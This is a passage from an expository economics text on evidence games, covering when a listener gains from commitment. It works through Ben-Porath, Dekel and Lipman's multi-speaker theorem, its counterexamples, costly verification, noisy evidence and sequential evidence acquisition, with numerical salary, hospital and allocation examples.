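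The difficulty arises because a small improvement in the agency's opinion of a design doesn't always improve the manufacturer's chance of approval. On a continuous scale with squared losses, a better opinion always brings a higher reward. Jiang finds that the same game then has a unique truth-leaning equilibrium in which the manufacturer always stays silent. For finite action sets, Jiang proposes adding a small random shock to the listener's payoffs. Silence then has some chance of approval, so a manufacturer with evidence of a fault strictly prefers to hide it. As the shock shrinks, this yields an equilibrium in which manufacturers always stay silent and the agency always rejects. Jiang proves that equilibria selected in this way always exist.

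### Evidence from experiments

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested the equivalence experimentally with a simple evidence game. Outcomes differed with and without commitment, and commitment had value. Osun and Ozbay show that aversion to lying can explain the result.

In the salary example, suppose a professor with bad news would accept a salary up to 15 lower to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, the professor earns 30 by revealing bad news and at least 50 by staying silent, so he still hides it and the dean's expected loss remains 150. With commitment, the dean can pay 40 for bad news and 55 for silence, which leads the professor to reveal bad news and reduces the loss to 37.5. Truth-leaning also assumes a preference for honesty, but one so slight that it only breaks ties, so the theorem does not cover speakers who will give up a noticeable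 amount of money to be honest.

The strength of this preference may depend on how the choice is presented. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) studied a payment scheme with two equilibria, one intended by its designer and one better for the workers. Explicitly describing false reports as lies made the workers' reports more truthful and raised the designer's payoff. The workers in this experiment made claims about their type but did not show hard evidence.

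## Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019): several speakers and differing preferences

The results so far concern a single speaker whose types all want the same thing. Many listeners hear from several speakers who compete or disagree. A dean may have one post that several departments want, or a government agency may have to decide whether to build a hospital that some residents want and others oppose. Ben-Porath and colleagues find a class of such problems in which the listener still needs neither commitment nor lotteries.

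### The model

Each speaker i has a type t<sub>i</sub>, which is independent of the other speakers' types. Each speaker can present all their evidence at once (normality). The listener chooses an action a, and u<sub>i</sub>(a) is that action's place on speaker i's scale. Positive types of speaker i want u<sub>i</sub>(a) to be as high as possible, and negative types want it as low as possible. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this assumption simple type dependence. It includes the case where all of a speaker's types want the same thing, since a speaker may have no negative types.

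The listener's payoff is

v(a, t) = u<sub>0</sub>(a) + Σ u<sub>i</sub>(a) v<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>),

where t lists all the types and the sum runs over the speakers. The term u<sub>0</sub>(a) is the part of the payoff that does not depend on anybody's type, such as the cost of the action. The weight v<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) is the listener's gain when the action moves one unit up speaker i's scale, and it can be negative. In the dean's problem, u<sub>i</sub>(a) is 1 if department i gets the post and 0 otherwise, u<sub>0</sub>(a) is always 0, and v<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) is the value to the dean of giving department i the post.

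Squared losses also fit. If the listener wants to match an action a to a value b, the payoff −(a − b)² equals −a² + 2ab − b². The last term does not affect the choice, so u<sub>0</sub>(a) is −a² and the weight is 2b.

### The theorem

Under these assumptions, some optimal rule has three properties:

- It leads to the same outcome as an equilibrium without commitment.
- It is deterministic.
- Each speaker's best report is the same whatever the other speakers' types and reports are.

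The last property is robust incentive compatibility. Requiring it does not make the listener worse off here, though in principle it could, because it excludes many rules that work only if speakers hold particular beliefs about each other. The listener therefore does not need to know what the speakers believe about their rivals, and the outcome need not change if the speakers report publicly, one after another.

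### One small game for each speaker

To find the equilibrium, Ben-Porath and colleagues construct a separate auxiliary game for each speaker. In speaker i's game, the listener only estimates v<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) and loses the squared error. Positive types want a high estimate and negative types a low one. If there are no negative types, this is the salary game between the professor and the dean.

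The auxiliary games work because, given the form of the listener's payoff, a higher estimate of v<sub>i</sub> never moves the listener's best action down speaker i's scale. A positive type therefore cannot lose by raising the estimate, whatever the other speakers do.

The proof starts from an optimal rule and groups together the types of speaker i that expect the same u<sub>i</sub> under it. If the rule treats types in a group differently, the listener can give them all the average treatment instead. Each type in the group still expects the same u<sub>i</sub>, so none has a new reason to lie. The other speakers do not know speaker i's type, so they face the same probabilities as before. The listener's expected payoff is unchanged because it depends only on the overall probability of each action and on the u<sub>i</sub> that each type expects. The listener only needs to know each speaker's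 group to carry out the averaged rule.

Now suppose the speakers play their auxiliary games, but each type may imitate only types in its own group. The listener then learns every speaker's group, and perhaps more, but still has no reason to depart from the rule. If the listener did prefer another response, a committed listener could give that response with a small probability and otherwise follow the rule. Nobody would have a reason to lie. Types that strictly preferred honesty still do if the probability is small enough, and types that were indifferent about imitating another type in their group already get the best estimate they can in the auxiliary game. The mixture would therefore beat the optimal rule, which is impossible.

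In the last step, types may again imitate members of other groups. Imitation does not get them an estimate they prefer, and the listener can respond to unexpected evidence with an estimate that gives no type a reason to present it. Given all the estimates, the listener can always choose a single best action, so lotteries are unnecessary.

### One good and two speakers

The method is easiest to apply with Dye evidence, where each type can either prove exactly what it is or prove nothing. Types that can prove their value can also stay silent. If all types of a speaker want the good, those with evidence show it only when their value exceeds the estimate for silence. That estimate, v*, must equal the average value of the types that stay silent:

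v* = E[v | no evidence or v ≤ v*].

The *Supplement to “Mechanisms with Evidence”* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves that this equation has exactly one solution. To find it, we start with the average value of the types without evidence. If the least valuable type with evidence is worth less than this average, we add it to the silent group and recalculate. We continue until the next type is worth at least the average.

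Suppose the listener has one good to give to one of two speakers. Speaker 1, like the professor in the salary example, is worth 30, 60 or 90 with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%, and only the type worth 60 lacks evidence. As in that example, the estimate for silence is 50, so v* is 50.

Speaker 2 is worth 20 or 100 with equal probability and, independently, has evidence of its value half the time. Its average value without evidence is 60. Adding the type that can prove it is worth 20 lowers the average to (20 + 100 + 20)/3, or about 46.7, which is v* for speaker 2.

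The listener gives the good to the speaker with the higher estimated value. Speaker 1's estimated value is always at least 50, so speaker 1 gets the good unless speaker 2 proves a value of 100, which happens with probability 25%. Speaker 1's value averages 60, so the listener's expected payoff is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70. The listener would expect 60 with no evidence and 80 knowing both values.

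Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an optimal rule for such problems in which the speaker with the highest v* is the favoured agent. The favoured agent gets the good unless a rival proves a value above that v*, in which case the good goes to whoever proves the highest value. Taken literally, this rule is not credible, because it gives speaker 1 the good even if speaker 1 proves a value of only 30 and speaker 2 is silent. The listener would rather choose speaker 2, whose average value is 46.7. But if the listener does so, the speaker 1 type with value 30 stays silent and still gets the good, so the outcome is the same. At least one optimal rule is credible here, but not all are, in contrast to Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model.

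### Speakers who want opposite things

With negative types, unsupported claims can also carry information. Suppose each resident's net benefit from a new hospital is equally likely to be −60, −20, 20 or 60, and half the residents at each level can prove their benefit with documents. The agency wants to build the hospital if the total benefit is positive.

Residents who would benefit want the agency to overestimate their benefit, and those who would lose want it to overestimate their loss, so both are willing to state truthfully which side they are on. A supporter who could prove a benefit of 20 withholds the documents, so the agency assigns a supporter without proof a benefit of (20 + 60 + 20)/3, or about 33.3. By the same reasoning, it assigns −33.3 to an opponent without proof. If one resident proves a benefit of 60 and another opposes the hospital without proof, the total is 26.7 and the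 agency builds the hospital.

Such claims are useless if the people who want a decision are the ones the listener least wants to make it for. For example, if reluctant employees would do a task better than keen ones, a keen employee without evidence has a reason to pose as reluctant. In equilibrium, the listener then relies on evidence alone.

### Where the theorem fails

Commitment can be valuable when types' preferences differ in more than direction. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues' supplement, the listener can provide a good at a cost of 3. The speaker values the good at 5 or 1 with equal probability and has no evidence. The listener cares about the speaker's benefit as well as the cost, and loses one unit for each unit of money paid to the speaker. The optimal rule provides the good to the type that values it at 5 and pays the other type 1 to admit its low value. The listener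 gains 5 − 3 = 2 from the first type and loses 1 on the second, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Without commitment, the listener would not pay a speaker who had admitted a low value, so both types ask for the good and the listener's expected payoff is 0.

Another of their examples depends on a threat. Types α and β can each prove what they are. Type α gets 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2, type β gets the reverse, and both get −1 from action 3. The listener gets 1 from giving a type whichever of actions 1 and 2 it likes less, 0 from giving it the other, and −1 from action 3. With commitment, the listener can threaten to answer silence with action 3. Both types then prove what they are, and the listener gets 1. Without commitment, the threat is not credible, because action 3 is always the listener's worst choice. Both types then stay silent, and the listener's expected payoff is 0.5 if the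 types are equally likely.

Even types that rank all the actions in the same order can violate simple type dependence, because the condition requires a common scale that also applies to lotteries. An example from Hancart works with these numbers. Type A has probability 0.4 and no evidence. Type B can prove that it is B or stay silent.

| Action | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff | Listener's payoff from A | Listener's payoff from B |
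|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Without commitment, the listener would answer proof with action 1, so B shows it only if silence also leads to action 1. The listener can then do no better than take action 2 for everybody, which gives an expected payoff of 1.54. A committed listener can answer proof with action 2 and silence with a lottery that gives action 1 with probability 0.3 and action 3 with probability 0.7. Type B expects a payoff of 0.7 either way, so it is willing to show its proof, and the listener's expected payoff rises to 1.58. The lottery works because type A strictly prefers it to action 2, while B is indifferent between them.

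The form of the listener's payoff matters too. In another example from the supplement, both types value a good at 1 and also want money. The listener gets 1 from giving the good to type β or withholding it from type α, and −1 from the opposite decision. Only α has evidence. Each unit of money paid to the speaker costs the listener λ, which is between 0 and 1. The optimal rule gives β the good and pays α one unit of money for proving its type. If λ is 0.5, the listener expects (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Without commitment, α receives nothing for its proof, so it stays silent and the listener expects 0.

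In the salary example, paying for bad news defeats the purpose, because the dean wants the news in order to pay less. Here the listener wants the news in order to withhold the good, and rewarding the speaker with money costs the listener less than giving up the good. Ben-Porath and colleagues' payoff formula excludes this case, because it implies that if a speaker is indifferent between two actions, the difference in the listener's payoff between them cannot depend on the speaker's type.

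When types are correlated, only the robustness part of the theorem can fail. In the supplement's example, speaker 1 competes for a good with speaker 2, whose value is either low or high and always visible. Speaker 1's value is usually slightly below speaker 2's when speaker 2's is low, and slightly above it when speaker 2's is high. The listener therefore gives the good to a silent speaker 1 only when speaker 2's value is high. A rare type of speaker 1 has a value between speaker 2's two possible values and can prove it. If it does, it gets the good only when speaker 2's value is low. This type believes that speaker 2's value is low with probability 3/4, so it shows its proof, but it would hide the proof if it knew that speaker 2's value was high. The optimal rule is still deterministic and matches an equilibrium without commitment.

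### Checking at a cost

In another group of models, speakers have no evidence, but the listener can pay to learn a speaker's type. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that one can calculate the optimal rule for some of these models as if the speakers had Dye evidence. But the listener may need commitment to carry out that rule.

Suppose speaker 1 is known to be worth 50, speaker 2 is worth 20 or 100 with equal probability, and checking a speaker costs 10. The equivalent evidence problem subtracts 10 from both of speaker 2's values, then adds 10/0.5 = 20 to the lower one, where 0.5 is the probability of that type. Speaker 2's adjusted values are therefore 30 and 90, and the lower type has no evidence. Speaker 1 is the favourite and loses the good only when speaker 2's adjusted value is 90. In the original problem, the listener therefore checks every claim of 100 and gives speaker 2 the good if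 the claim is true. The listener's expected payoff is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70.

Under this rule nobody lies, so every check confirms a true claim. A listener without commitment would rather skip the check and save the 10, but if the listener stopped checking, speaker 2 would always claim to be worth 100. In the best equilibrium without commitment, the low type lies half the time, which makes the listener just willing to check every claim. The listener's expected payoff is 67.5. This problem does not arise with real evidence, because the speaker supplies the proof and the listener doesn't have to check.

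### How the theorem relates to the earlier ones

Even with a single speaker, none of the earlier theorems contains this one, because they all require every type to have the same preferences.

| Result | Evidence | Speaker's types | Listener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) | Normality not needed | Same preferences | Any, but only two actions |
| Sher (2011) | Normality not needed | Same preferences | Concave in the speaker's payoff |
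| Hart and colleagues | Normality | Same preferences | Single-peaked, with no lotteries |
| Ben-Porath and colleagues | Normality | Same or opposite preferences | u<sub>0</sub>(a) + Σ u<sub>i</sub>(a)v<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) |

The new theorem also does not contain the earlier ones. Sher's concave functions can differ between types in any way, whereas here a type affects only the weight on the speaker's scale. But the term u<sub>0</sub>(a) lets the listener care about differences between actions when the speaker does not. Sher's model excludes the employer who cares which of two offices a recruit joins, but the new theorem covers this case as long as the employer's preference does not depend on the recruit's type.

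The most similar result is the version of Hart and colleagues' result that allows lotteries. That version places a condition on lotteries, which Ben-Porath and colleagues' formula always satisfies, because among lotteries that give the speaker the same payoff, the one with the highest expected u<sub>0</sub>(a) is best for the listener whatever the speaker's type. So with one speaker and no negative types, Ben-Porath and colleagues' assumptions are a special case of Hart and colleagues'.

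### Noisy evidence

All these models assume that evidence is perfectly accurate. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that the result of Glazer and Rubinstein and of Sher can fail when it is not.

In a variant of the salary example, noise can make commitment valuable. A professor is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability and takes a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The professor wants the highest expected salary, and the dean's loss is again the squared error. Without commitment, the dean pays 80 after a pass and 20 after a fail, and the expected loss is 1,600. A professor worth 0 will not admit it, because the dean would then pay 0.

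A committed dean can offer a choice between a sure salary of 23 and a contract that pays 95 for a pass and 5 for a fail. The type worth 0 expects 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 5 = 23 from the contract, so it is willing to take the sure salary. The type worth 100 expects 77 and takes the contract. The expected loss falls to 1,177. Both types like money equally, but they value the contract differently because they have different chances of passing. This lets the dean separate them, but only by promising to pay 23 to someone known to be worth 0.

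Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, consider speakers who know their type and choose how to generate evidence without knowing exactly what it will show, as a lawyer may when calling a witness. They prove that commitment has no value under conditions that are stricter about the listener's preferences than those in their 2019 theorem but always hold when there are only two outcomes. An employer who can only hire or reject an applicant therefore does not need commitment, but one who sets a wage may. The published version, *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026), focuses instead on when the listener can work out which evidence to request without knowing anybody's preferences.

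### Evidence that speakers must pay for

Commitment matters again when speakers bear the cost of obtaining evidence. In *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) study a listener with one good to give to one of several speakers, who do not yet know their own values. Each speaker can pay to learn and prove their value. When the speakers are alike, the listener does best to ask them one at a time in random order, without telling them their position. The listener gives the good to the first speaker whose value exceeds a threshold, or to the speaker with the highest value if none exceeds it.

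Suppose there are two speakers, each with a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. A speaker who knew they were first would expect to get the good with probability 0.625, and one who knew they were second would expect to get it with probability 0.75. A speaker who does not know their place expects to get it with probability 2/3. If evidence costs 0.65 of what the good is worth to the speaker, speakers will pay for it when the order is hidden, but a speaker who knew they were first would refuse.

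This rule is not credible. The listener bears none of the cost, so after seeing a first value just above the threshold, they would rather ask the second speaker too. If the speakers expected the listener always to ask both, each would have only an even chance of getting the good, and neither would pay 0.65. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume commitment throughout and describe their result as a benchmark for the best the listener could achieve.
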